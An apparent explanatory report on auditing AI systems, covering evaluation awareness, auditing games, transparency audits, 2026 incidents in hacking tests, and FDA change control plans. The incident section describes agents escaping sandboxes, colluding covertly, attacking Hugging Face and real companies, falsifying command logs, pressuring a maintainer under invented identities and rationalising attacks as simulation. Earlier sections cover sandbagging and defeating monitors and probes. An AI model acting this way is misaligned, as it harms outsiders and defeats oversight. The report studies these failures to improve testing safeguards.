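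Suppressing evaluation awareness can also falsely reassure auditors. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) distinguished two kinds in the reasoning of Qwen3-32B, an openly available model. Sometimes the model supposed that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions, and sometimes that the user was testing its boundaries. It complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it supposed the test was of following instructions. An intervention could therefore remove much of the overall awareness but leave the part that matters for safety untouched. Auditors who report that steering reduced awareness should say which kind it reduced.

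Apollo's claim that training can't easily suppress signals in the activations also needs qualifying. Taylor and colleagues forbade their red team from training models to defeat white-box detectors, because earlier work had shown it could be done. If a developer has used a probe as a training target, a clean reading from that probe is weak evidence. An auditor would have to ask whether the developer had done this, or use probes the developer has never seen.

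### How much a successful game proves

Even a long run of successful games would leave serious doubt about whether the results apply to commercial models. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that researchers usually plant behaviours by *narrow fine-tuning*, brief training on one topic, and that results can vary a lot with how they do it. It is unclear whether a tool that helps auditors find planted behaviours will also help them find ones that arose without being planted.

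The artificial models could be easier or harder to audit than real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's internal representations, so a fault that developed gradually over months of training might be harder to see. Taylor and colleagues suspect that their sandbaggers were unusually hard to catch in one way. The red team had trained the underperformance in directly, so the models did not have to plan it in their written reasoning, where a monitor might have noticed it. But a model that sandbags for reasons of its own might resist the one-example training that unlocked Cedar.

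A failed auditing game is more informative than a successful one. If auditors with full access to the weights miss a planted fault, they have shown that their method can miss such faults. If they find it, they have shown that the method works on one type of model, and that result may not carry over to others. In AuditBench, several tools that helped on models trained on documents did harm on other models, and nobody knows which of these a future frontier model will resemble. A developer can reasonably cite a successful game as a reason to use a method, but not as proof that its commercial model has no hidden objective.

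### Auditing what a company has disclosed

An auditor can also examine a company's statements about a model instead of the model itself. A *transparency audit* checks whether these statements are true and complete. To check that they are true, the auditor traces each claim in the published report to a record, such as a test log or a contract. To check that they are complete, the auditor starts with the records and looks for anything important missing from the report. If a developer publishes three successful safety tests but leaves out seven failures, the published results may be genuine, but the auditor will discover the failures only by asking for the log of every test the developer ran.

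This work requires examining few activations but a lot of paperwork. A dangerous model can also pass if the company has described its dangers honestly.

Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) set out in *Audit Cards* what a report on an AI evaluation should disclose. Their template covers six kinds of context, and auditors using it should justify their choices, state their assumptions and acknowledge their limits throughout. They then scored 20 reports on leading models, published between 2023 and early 2025 by developers and outside evaluators. Each item received 2 points if the report covered it fully, 1 if it covered it minimally and 0 if it left it out. The last column of the table gives examples of records that would let an auditor verify each item.

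| Context | What the report should disclose | Average score | Records to check it against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | The auditors' expertise and background | 0.75 | Employment histories, earlier reports |
| What | The scope and purpose, plans to repeat the test, and when its result becomes obsolete | 1.25 | The version tested and the version in use |
| How | The procedure and the meaning of its scores | 1.15 | Test code, raw outputs, a sample of repeated tests |
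| Access and resources | The kind of access, computing power, time and funding | 0.35 | The access agreement, account logs |
| Integrity | How the company chose and paid the auditors | 0.15 | Contracts, invoices, shareholdings |
| Review | Independent review and a way to submit corrections | 1.10 | Reviewers' comments, earlier drafts, requested redactions |

The reports covered the tests in the most detail and the auditors' working conditions in the least. Only seven of the 20 specified the auditors' resources. Three gave details of selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, but mostly for the people who took the tests for comparison with the model, rather than for the auditors. None stated what would make its result obsolete, so they all lacked the validity conditions that continuous verification depends on.

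Rules were no more demanding. Staufer and colleagues examined 21 governance frameworks, including laws, voluntary standards and companies' own policies. Eight called for disclosures about integrity, and two for disclosures about access and resources. The survey predates the 2026 agreements, some of which improve on this. Transluce has promised to publish which of its access requests OpenAI refused, which would fill one of the largest gaps.

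These scores measure only how much a report discloses. A report would earn full marks for review if its writers disclosed that nobody had reviewed it and explained why. A poor evaluation can therefore score highly, and Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that readers will struggle to verify a card's claims. They note that other fields deal with fraud through formal scrutiny and sometimes in court. They also warn that thorough reporting takes time, which small auditors may not have.

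A transparency auditor has to distinguish legitimate omissions from convenient ones. ISED accepts three reasons to withhold parts of an evaluation: the test questions contain dangerous knowledge, the methods would help someone attack the model, or publication would let developers train future models on the test. Even then, it says evaluators should describe how they built and checked the test, and consider sharing the details with governments or other trusted bodies. None of these reasons justifies withholding how long the evaluation took, who paid for it or what access the evaluators had.

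Evaluators can also mislead with accurate numbers. ISED gives the example of two models that score 83 and 87 on a test of 100 questions. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the first model's score runs from 74 to 89, so the second model may not be better. The hospital has the same problem if its developer announces that an update raised the ranking model's score from 83 to 87. An auditor should ask for the interval and for the results of any other tests the developer ran before choosing to publish that one.

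## Stress tests that reached real systems in 2026

A stress test of an *AI agent*, a model that uses tools to carry out long tasks on its own, can endanger people outside the company being audited, which an inspection of a model's weights or a company's records rarely does. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each found that agents they were testing for hacking skill had targeted people or organisations that had not agreed to take part.

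### What an authorised stress test contains

Companies have long hired specialists to break into their own systems, a practice called *penetration testing*. Without the owner's written consent, the test would be a crime, and that consent covers only what the owner has the right to offer. A bank can let testers attack its website but not its customers' computers. A stress test of an AI system needs much the same consent and limits.

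| Element | What it settles | For a test of the hospital's ranking model |
|---|---|---|
| Named targets | Which systems the test may touch | A copy of the model, and nothing else |
| Permitted actions | What testers and agents may do to those targets | Invented patients and hostile text in the complaint field; no logging in as staff |
| Sealed environment | How the test is cut off from everything else | The copy runs on a machine with no route to the live queue or the doctors' pagers |
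| Live supervision | Who or what watches while the test runs | The auditor, with software that checks every outgoing message |
| Stop rule | What ends the test, and who can end it | Any contact with a live system; the auditor or the medical director |
| Logs | What record remains | A full record on a machine that the tested system can't reach |
| Duty to report | Whom the testers tell if something escapes, and how soon | The hospital and anyone affected, the same day |

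These terms matter more for agents than for human testers. A human tester who strays onto a stranger's server will usually notice and stop, if only for fear of prosecution. Developers run agents through hacking tests many thousands of times, and the tests reward them for persisting and finding ways around obstacles.

### How a sealed test reached Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises that test whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It relied on a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment, to contain the agents.

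OpenAI reports that in May, agents in training began leaving each other notes on a shared internal server that supplied them with software. By 26 May, some had used a flaw in the server to get out of their sandbox and reach the internet, and an internal team noticed around that time. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that the run could continue. The agents' traffic knocked out the server on 4 July, and responders then found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI blocked the weak points it had identified and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

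From the next day, agents found new ways to exchange messages and get online. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face using flaws in its systems and login details that its users had exposed on the internet. They downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials and some internal data. They also used accounts belonging to customers of other companies. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warnings before the attack.

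Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking about its own data. OpenAI investigated after an alert on 19 July about activity inside its own network. On 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, it told Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible.

The environment failed, but supervision and the stop rule had failed earlier. Nobody can guarantee that a sandbox has no unknown flaws, whereas testers lose little by stopping a test after an alert. Stopping everything proved harder. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the main model's family by 23 July, but it then found another checkpoint from that family and shut it down on 29 July. A stop rule therefore needs an up-to-date list of everything that is running.

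The exercises made matters worse, because no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 and some were probably impossible. These 198 made up 93 per cent of the exercises the agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software around its commercial products can cut the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. That is encouraging for customers, but it doesn't protect outsiders from tests run without those safeguards.

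### An audit triggered by an event

OpenAI invited investigators from METR and Redwood Research for two days at the end of July. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for six days in all. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, selected by a search for signs of intrusion. For the last visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. Some of these were also in the first set. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators significantly expanded and revised their report as a result.

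They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. To check whether anything was missing, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board, although most transcripts had small gaps. Any auditor who receives records chosen by the company could use a similar check.

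The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, each supposed to work alone, had shared the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents risked spoiling their own results by running experiments to gather information for the group.

OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding or stealing solutions, but METR found a different motive. It found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers, and held back because they believed the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never built the check the agents expected. Hiding the answers better would not have removed this motive, so the difference matters for prevention.

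#### Limits of the investigation

Many agents tried to falsify the record of their actions. METR estimates that in over 7 per cent of its transcripts, an agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the cases it found were small and easy to spot. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The two organisations may be describing different records, but an auditor can't assume that a log is accurate if the tested agents could write to it. By 19 July, agents also had administrator access to the system that held the message board. OpenAI copied the messages for the investigators the next day. METR thinks it unlikely that agents altered the messages but can't rule it out.

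The AI agents that did most of the investigators' analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and wrote well over a thousand pages. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. One failed to make clear that an agent was being malicious and deceptive when it tried to change Hugging Face's code under an innocent description.

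GPT-5.6 Sol was itself one of the two models behind the attack and accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents. METR saw no sign that the model lied in its analysis, but isn't confident that it would have noticed. An openly available model running on OpenAI's machines could have given a second reading of the key transcripts without sending them to a rival.

The investigators could not question the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. Their scope excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public, and it limited the report to 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning. METR says OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free credits to run OpenAI's models. It also admits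 that some of its judgement calls took into account the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, a pressure that any audit faces if it depends on an invitation.

The findings about what the agents did are still well supported because they rest on an almost complete set of messages and transcripts. The report provides much less evidence about why the models were willing to do it. METR has since documented 44 incidents in which developers' agents defied users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. For the worst incidents, METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR could do neither with the main model in this case.

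### Anthropic's tests: an open connection and no target list

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which covered 141,006 test runs. Anthropic began it on 23 July and halted all its hacking tests the same day. By 24 July, the company had found that its Claude models had broken into three real organisations, in incidents dating back to April.

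All three incidents happened in *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which a model must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Irregular, an outside company, provided the test environment. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The instructions also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

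In one exercise, the invented target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached several hundred rows of its data. Each time, it recognised that the company was real but carried on. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour, including one at a security firm, whose credentials it then used. An internal research model looked at about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the company was real.

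Anthropic tried to notify the three organisations on 27 July but had yet to reach one of them. Neither of the other two had noticed the intrusion. Notification was quick once Anthropic knew about an intrusion, but could come months after it happened. The environment, target list and supervision had all failed. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after its tests, though it had monitored some high-risk tests live.

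Anthropic first counted three incidents, but in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, it found a set that its search had missed. That set contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Preparing for the outside audit had therefore exposed an error before the audit began. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, of which software picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no other case as serious. METR's agreement with Anthropic runs for an initial eight weeks and allows staff to share confidential information.

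In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude kept stating that everything it saw was part of a simulation. It later concluded instead that Claude had been biased towards that belief and reckless in pursuing the task. Researchers had rerun the models from points in the original transcripts with altered evidence. Mythos 5 kept attacking when the evidence made it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model may have stopped by luck in the original run, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

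Opus 4.7, by contrast, went ahead with the attack much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. This is good evidence that a written target list can restrain some models, although Mythos 5's behaviour shows why testers can't rely on one alone.

### AISI's 122 runs

AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models. It deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, because it wanted to measure what a capable attacker could do with a model. Its *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs.

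Mythos 5 took 17 of these unsanctioned actions across nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs. These figures are a poor guide to how often the models would misbehave elsewhere, partly because the runs influenced one another. One agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a publicly used software project. It invented several identities and used them to press a volunteer maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm. However, AISI concedes that several cases came close to causing harm, and that preventing it depended on people being alert.

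AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert, so the stop rule worked. But supervision failed, because the alert came from general network monitoring rather than anything designed to watch the test. The test also lacked an effective target list. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet. Some instructions also misled agents into believing that the exercise had no permitted solution, but other agents misbehaved even with the instructions needed to solve it properly.

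| Case | Environment | Target list | Supervision | Notification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents escaped through unknown flaws | Agents joined the attack although they recognised it was outside their tasks | Staff let a run continue after an alert two weeks before the attack | OpenAI told Hugging Face a week after the attack ended |
| Anthropic | Left open by mistake | None | Mostly samples of transcripts, after the tests | Within days of discovery, but up to months after the event |
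| AISI | Left open on purpose | No stated limits on internet use | General network monitoring only | AISI told GitHub, which hosts the project, before publishing its account |

### New conditions for testing

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, and briefly its own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out the conditions under which both have resumed. Outside organisations that test unreleased models with weaker safeguards against hacking must commit to them:

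- Tests run by default in a sandbox with no internet access, and testers verify this before every evaluation. The only permitted connection is to the model itself.
- The tested model first looks for ways out of the sandbox, under close human supervision, and has instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.
- Testers confirm that each exercise has a solution.
- The instructions state the targets, permitted actions and network limits. They give these limits as orders ("You should not access the internet"), because a statement that there is no internet may turn out to be false.
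- A monitor that knows the scope watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If a run leaves the scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

Each condition addresses a fault in at least one of the three cases. The last condition depends on the quality of the monitor. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its incidents. But a separate set, which read the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed Mythos 5's attack because they, like the model, accepted the argument that it was in a simulation. A monitor should therefore judge what an agent does to the network, regardless of the reasons the agent gives.

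The list covers most of what a penetration tester would expect, but it sets no deadline for telling outsiders that a test has reached their systems. This is a serious omission because most of the organisations in these cases didn't know who had attacked them, or even that anyone had.

OpenAI withdrew ExploitGym and cut its test environments off from the server that agents had abused. It is also building tools to halt tests quickly across the company. AISI now requires a justification for any internet access, and is adding live monitoring as well as checks that exercises are solvable. The promises of embedded access for outside evaluators came in September.

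All of these changes are voluntary. The Next Web's *Anthropic has resumed the tests in which its models attacked real companies* points out that no independent regulator checks whether a test environment is safe. Responsibility is also unclear when an outside company builds the environment and a developer supplies the model. An auditor could at least inspect the sandbox before a test and try the stop button, neither of which requires access to the model's weights.

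### Do realistic tests need live conditions?

The case for testing in live conditions is that artificial tests can give the wrong answer. Real attackers can download tools and look things up, so an agent tested without internet access may appear less dangerous than it is. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, which is known as evaluation awareness. AISI says its incident was the first time it had seen autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. Anthropic's ordinary pre-release checks had not shown that its models would behave so badly.

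Anthropic ran a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models were willing to do so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic also tried to recreate the Mythos 5 incident. In that recreation, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real internet.

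But two of the three organisations, OpenAI and Anthropic, intended their tests to be sealed, so the harm to Hugging Face and to the companies that Claude attacked did not result from a decision to make the tests more realistic. AISI did choose an open connection, mainly so that agents could download tools. A list of approved download sites could have met much of that need, and AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations.

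These tests also put the risk on people other than those who benefited. Developers and governments learned what the models could do, while Hugging Face had to deal with a break-in and a volunteer had to fend off a campaign by invented people. Valuable findings don't make up for the lack of consent, especially when testers could ask for it. A company could volunteer its own systems as targets, as clients of penetration testers do, and testers could block access to every other address. That would still miss some behaviour, such as an agent's willingness to deceive strangers, which testers would have to study with actors or volunteers.

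Anthropic still allows tests that need the internet. Before one of its unreleased models is used in one, the company will work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope. This condition is reasonable if their conclusion can be checked by someone other than Anthropic and the evaluator, who both want the test to go ahead.

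## Pre-approved changes to medical AI: the FDA's change control plans

When developers repair a fault exposed by a stress test, earlier evidence that the rest of the model works may no longer apply. This is a serious problem in medicine, because regulators approve a device based on tests of one particular version. Medical models still need updating, since hospitals buy new scanners, treatments change and the mix of patients shifts. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore lets developers agree with it in advance what they may change and what tests the changed version must pass.

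### Good results that did not carry over

A sepsis model from Epic, which supplies patient record software to many American hospitals, shows how fragile the original evidence can be. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if they get antibiotics early. Epic's model recalculated each patient's risk every 15 minutes. Epic developed it with data collected from three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and reported an *AUC* of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

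*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with the records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. The model's AUC was only 0.63.

At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which only 843 involved sepsis. Its *sensitivity*, the share of all sepsis cases that it flagged, was 33 per cent, and staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. In only 183 of the 843 cases had clinicians not given antibiotics in time. A different threshold would have changed the balance between missed cases and false alarms, but not the AUC.

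The study covered one hospital system, so the model may have done better elsewhere. But a hospital relying on Epic's figures could not have known how the model would perform on its own patients.

STAT, a health news outlet, reported in October 2022 that Epic had revised its definition of when sepsis begins and made the model less dependent on doctors' orders for antibiotics. A model that relies on those orders partly detects what the doctor already suspects. Epic also began advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. The 2021 figures therefore describe an older version, and each hospital that follows this advice has a slightly different model that needs its own test.

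### The three parts of a plan

In the United States, the developer of an authorised medical device must generally make a new submission to the FDA for a change that affects the device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. The FDA proposed an alternative for AI in 2019, and Congress authorised it in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Under a *predetermined change control plan*, the developer describes future changes when it first applies to sell the device. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the developer can make those changes without another submission.

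The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). It has the same three-part structure as the December 2024 edition, which gives detailed advice and worked examples. The table applies the three parts to the hospital's ranking model, as if its developer wanted to sell it in the United States.

| Part | What the developer sets out | Possible entry for the ranking model |
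|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, how often it will happen, whether software or people will make it, and whether every hospital will get the same version | Retrain once a year on recent patients to reduce false alarms for heart attacks; one version for all hospitals |
| Modification protocol | Methods for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update, with pass marks fixed in advance | Test on patients from hospitals that supplied no training data; a minimum sensitivity for heart attacks |
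| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change alone and of all changes together, and how the tests address the risks | Fewer false alarms, but a risk of ranking women's heart attacks or other patients' strokes too low |

The protocol contains most of the safeguards. The developer must keep the test data away from the people who build the model. The FDA says the test data should generally come from several sites that did not supply the training data, and Epic's experience shows why this matters. The developer should also compare each update with both the original device and the latest version.

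If an update misses its pass mark, the developer must record the failure and not release the update. The developer may test again only if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. A corrupted data file might be such a cause.

A change control plan resembles the scope of authorisation that the hospital's auditor would receive, except that it gives someone permission to patch the model. It has an important weakness: the FDA approves the test in advance, but the developer runs it, decides whether the update has passed and keeps the results in its own records. If the developer later submits the device for another reason, it has to summarise the changes it has made, but the FDA doesn't intend to review again whether they were adequate.

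The law is the main deterrent against cheating. The guidance is not binding, but Congress has given the plans a basis in law, and a developer that departs from its authorised plan will generally be selling an "adulterated" and "misbranded" device. The FDA can seize such devices or go to court to stop their sale.

### What may change without a new submission

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that reads signals such as blood pressure and heart rhythm and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its change control plan allows the developer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity stays within a fixed margin of the original device's.

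In the first scenario, the developer retrains the model and tests it as promised. False alarms fall significantly and sensitivity stays within the margin. The developer updates the instructions, tells users and releases the new version without a new submission.

In the second scenario, the retrained model has the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate as before, but it can now predict instability before it begins. The developer wants to advertise this but needs a new submission to do so, because the plan included neither the claim nor a method for testing it. The improvement might help patients, but nobody has agreed how often an early warning must be right. Nurses may also react differently to a warning about the next hour than to an alarm about the present.

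A planned change can also require a new submission if the developer doesn't make it the way the plan described. Another of the FDA's examples is software that recommends ventilator settings. The developer retrains it for a group of patients named in the plan, but has to use a different *reference standard* from the one it promised. The reference standard is the method for deciding the right answer in each test case, such as a vote among three specialists. Changing the standard can make a model look better without improving it, so the FDA would want to see the new evidence first.

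For the hospital's ranking model, a plan could cover retraining on more heart attack cases or accepting readings from a new brand of monitor. It could also cover a version tuned for patients over 75, if the FDA had authorised the device for all adults. Extending the device to children would normally need a new submission. The FDA is also willing to consider plans in which the software updates itself, or in which each hospital gets its own version, as Epic's customers now may. The developer must explain which local conditions justify a different version, and the FDA suggests setting clear limits on automatic updates.

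These limits make a plan useful mainly for predictable maintenance. It helps little with urgent, unforeseen repairs, which chatbot developers can make without asking for permission.

### An update that passes and one that fails

The FDA doesn't set a minimum sensitivity for all devices, and its examples use letters in place of numbers. Suppose the ranking model's plan requires the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for heart attack sensitivity to be at least 90 per cent. The developer retrains the model and tests it on 500 patients who had heart attacks. The model finds 465 of them, or 93 per cent.

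The *Wilson interval* is a common way to calculate the range of true sensitivities that fits such a result. For an observed rate p in n cases, its lower end is

[p + z²/2n − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. The upper end has a plus sign before the square root term. With p = 0.93 and n = 500, the interval runs from 0.904 to 0.949, so the update passes.

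Another developer might find 93 of 100 cases. The observed rate is the same, but the interval is much wider and the update fails.

| True cases in the test | Cases found | Observed sensitivity | 95 per cent Wilson interval | Result | Fewest cases that would pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 465 | 0.93 | 0.904–0.949 | Pass | 464 |
| 100 | 93 | 0.93 | 0.863–0.966 | Fail | 96 |

The second model may be just as good as the first, but its developer hasn't tested it on enough patients to show this. A model with an observed rate of 93 per cent needs about 385 true cases to pass. Collecting them takes time, because most patients don't have the condition. If heart attacks were as common among the hospital's patients as sepsis was in Michigan, a test with 500 true cases would need about 7,500 patients.

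A larger test also makes a good update less likely to fail by chance. An update with a true sensitivity of 93 per cent would pass about six times in ten with 500 cases, but only about one time in six with 100. To be fairly sure that such an update will pass, a developer would therefore need more than 500 cases.

The test becomes weaker if a developer can keep submitting new versions until one passes. An update with a true sensitivity of exactly 90 per cent has about a 2 per cent chance of passing with 500 cases. If the developer tried ten such versions, each on new patients, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 17 per cent. If the developer reused the same patients, it would also gradually learn what performs well on them. The FDA asks developers how they will prevent this, and anyone who inspects the records should ask how many versions the developer tested before one passed.

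The plan also needs a limit on false alarms, because a model could achieve 100 per cent sensitivity by ranking every patient as urgent. It should set pass marks for important groups of patients too. The 465 successes could consist of 325 out of 340 men and 140 out of 160 women. The model would then pass the overall test despite finding only 87.5 per cent of women's heart attacks, compared with 96 per cent of men's.

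If each version is allowed to lose up to two percentage points of sensitivity compared with the one before, five updates could lower sensitivity by ten points even if every update passed its test. Comparing every update with the original device, as the FDA recommends, limits the total loss to two points.

### Few devices have plans

Most developers do not use these plans. Of the 168 devices with machine learning that the FDA authorised in 2024, only 28 (16.7 per cent) had one, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology. *AEGIS*, a proposal for supervising medical AI after release, reports that the FDA authorised more than 1,500 such devices between 1995 and June 2026. Developers generally keep these devices *locked*, meaning the model doesn't change between controlled updates.

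A more recent study, *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026), examined how often developers of AI devices use the plans and what they disclose about them. It also found low use. A news report on the research, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), presents this as a "missed opportunity" to improve devices. Low use could also mean that many developers have no updates in mind or would rather make a new submission when they need one, and it doesn't show that patients are worse off.

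Fibresolve is software that helps diagnose a lung disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes how its developer updated the model under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device. The new version had to meet the same statistical targets as the original for overall sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom the model correctly clears). No patient could appear in both the training and test data, and the developer had to check that the update was not materially worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients.

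These conditions are sensible, and the check on groups addresses the problem that an overall pass mark can hide. But one published update is weak evidence of the quality of the other plans, which is hard to judge from outside. The FDA recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes, the tests and the pass marks, but developers may leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

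Public information about the devices themselves is also often limited. Of the 168 summaries from 2024, only 77 reported patients' sex, race or ethnicity, and only 26 reported race or ethnicity. A hospital that wanted to know whether a device still worked for its Black patients after an update would usually have no published baseline.

#### Monitoring after an update

A test shows how a device performs on the patients in the test, so someone must also monitor it in clinical use. The FDA expects developers to monitor safety and performance as they make changes under a plan. It asks how they will track harm from each version, detect worse results in particular groups and, if necessary, return devices to an earlier version. But these are questions for developers to consider, and in response to one of them a developer may explain why it needs no special monitoring plan. *From Bench to Bedside*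 explains that draft FDA guidance issued in 2025 also discusses monitoring for *data drift*, a change in the inputs that a model receives.

Reports of harm will not fill the gap. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture gradual decline, which is not a reportable event. If the ranking model's sensitivity slid from 95 to 91 per cent over a year, it would miss four more of every hundred heart attacks. These misses would be spread over many shifts, and each would look like an isolated mistake. Only someone who regularly compared the rankings with the final diagnoses would notice the decline.

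Some developers may use an *AI judge*, a language model that grades other models' answers, to help them choose between possible updates. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance sets no thresholds for validating such judges. In a 2026 discussion paper, the FDA suggests that developers could benchmark modified devices again and asks how to evaluate an AI supervisor, but doesn't specify what evidence should support an update that a judge has selected.

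This matters because a model may learn to score well with the judge instead of helping patients, and judges from different developers may share the same errors. The evidence for both problems comes mainly from preprints, which have not yet been peer reviewed. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* proposes that developers document an independent clinical evaluation of any update selected in this way. That seems a reasonable precaution, since a plan's pass mark means little if the judge is unreliable.

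### Substantial modification in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has a similar arrangement for all high-risk systems. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, which establishes that the system meets the Act's requirements. The system needs a new assessment after a *substantial modification*. A change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

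The Act explicitly allows for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance, included them in the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) gives periodic retraining within agreed limits as an example of such a change. It also lists changes that could be substantial even though the model's weights stay the same, such as a new procedure for overruling the system or a different source of data.

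The provider of the ranking model could therefore specify yearly retraining and a minimum sensitivity of 0.90 in both jurisdictions. The FDA would review the plan as part of its decision on the device, and in the EU the planned changes would form part of the conformity assessment. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) notes that American law leaves such decisions to agencies for particular sectors, whereas the AI Act covers continual learning in high-risk systems generally.

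The FDA's approach offers developers much more practical help, because it explains what to write in a plan and gives examples of changes that fall outside one. The EU rules are broader but untested, since the main requirements for high-risk systems don't apply yet. Neither the FDA nor the EU specifies how accurate a particular device must be, so if a weak pass mark is accepted at the first review, many mediocre updates could get through.

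### Small changes that add up inside the limits

Doctors and nurses learn from experience when to trust a model. Even an update that stays within every agreed limit can make that experience misleading. Ferrario and Hatherley discuss *update opacity*, in which users can't explain why a model's answer for the same patient changed after an update.

They illustrate it with an invented system that helps doctors decide whether to treat a stroke patient on site, transfer them to a specialist centre or wait. After eight months, new software on the hospitals' scanners alters the images, so the provider retrains the model. Overall accuracy improves slightly and the update stays within the approved limits. But the system now recommends transfers more often for some elderly patients, and more borderline cases switch from one recommendation to another.

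Four days later, a junior doctor who doesn't know about the update follows a recommendation to wait, and the patient deteriorates. The provider can show that the system met its requirements, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when the system arrived, but neither can show that the doctor knew what had changed.

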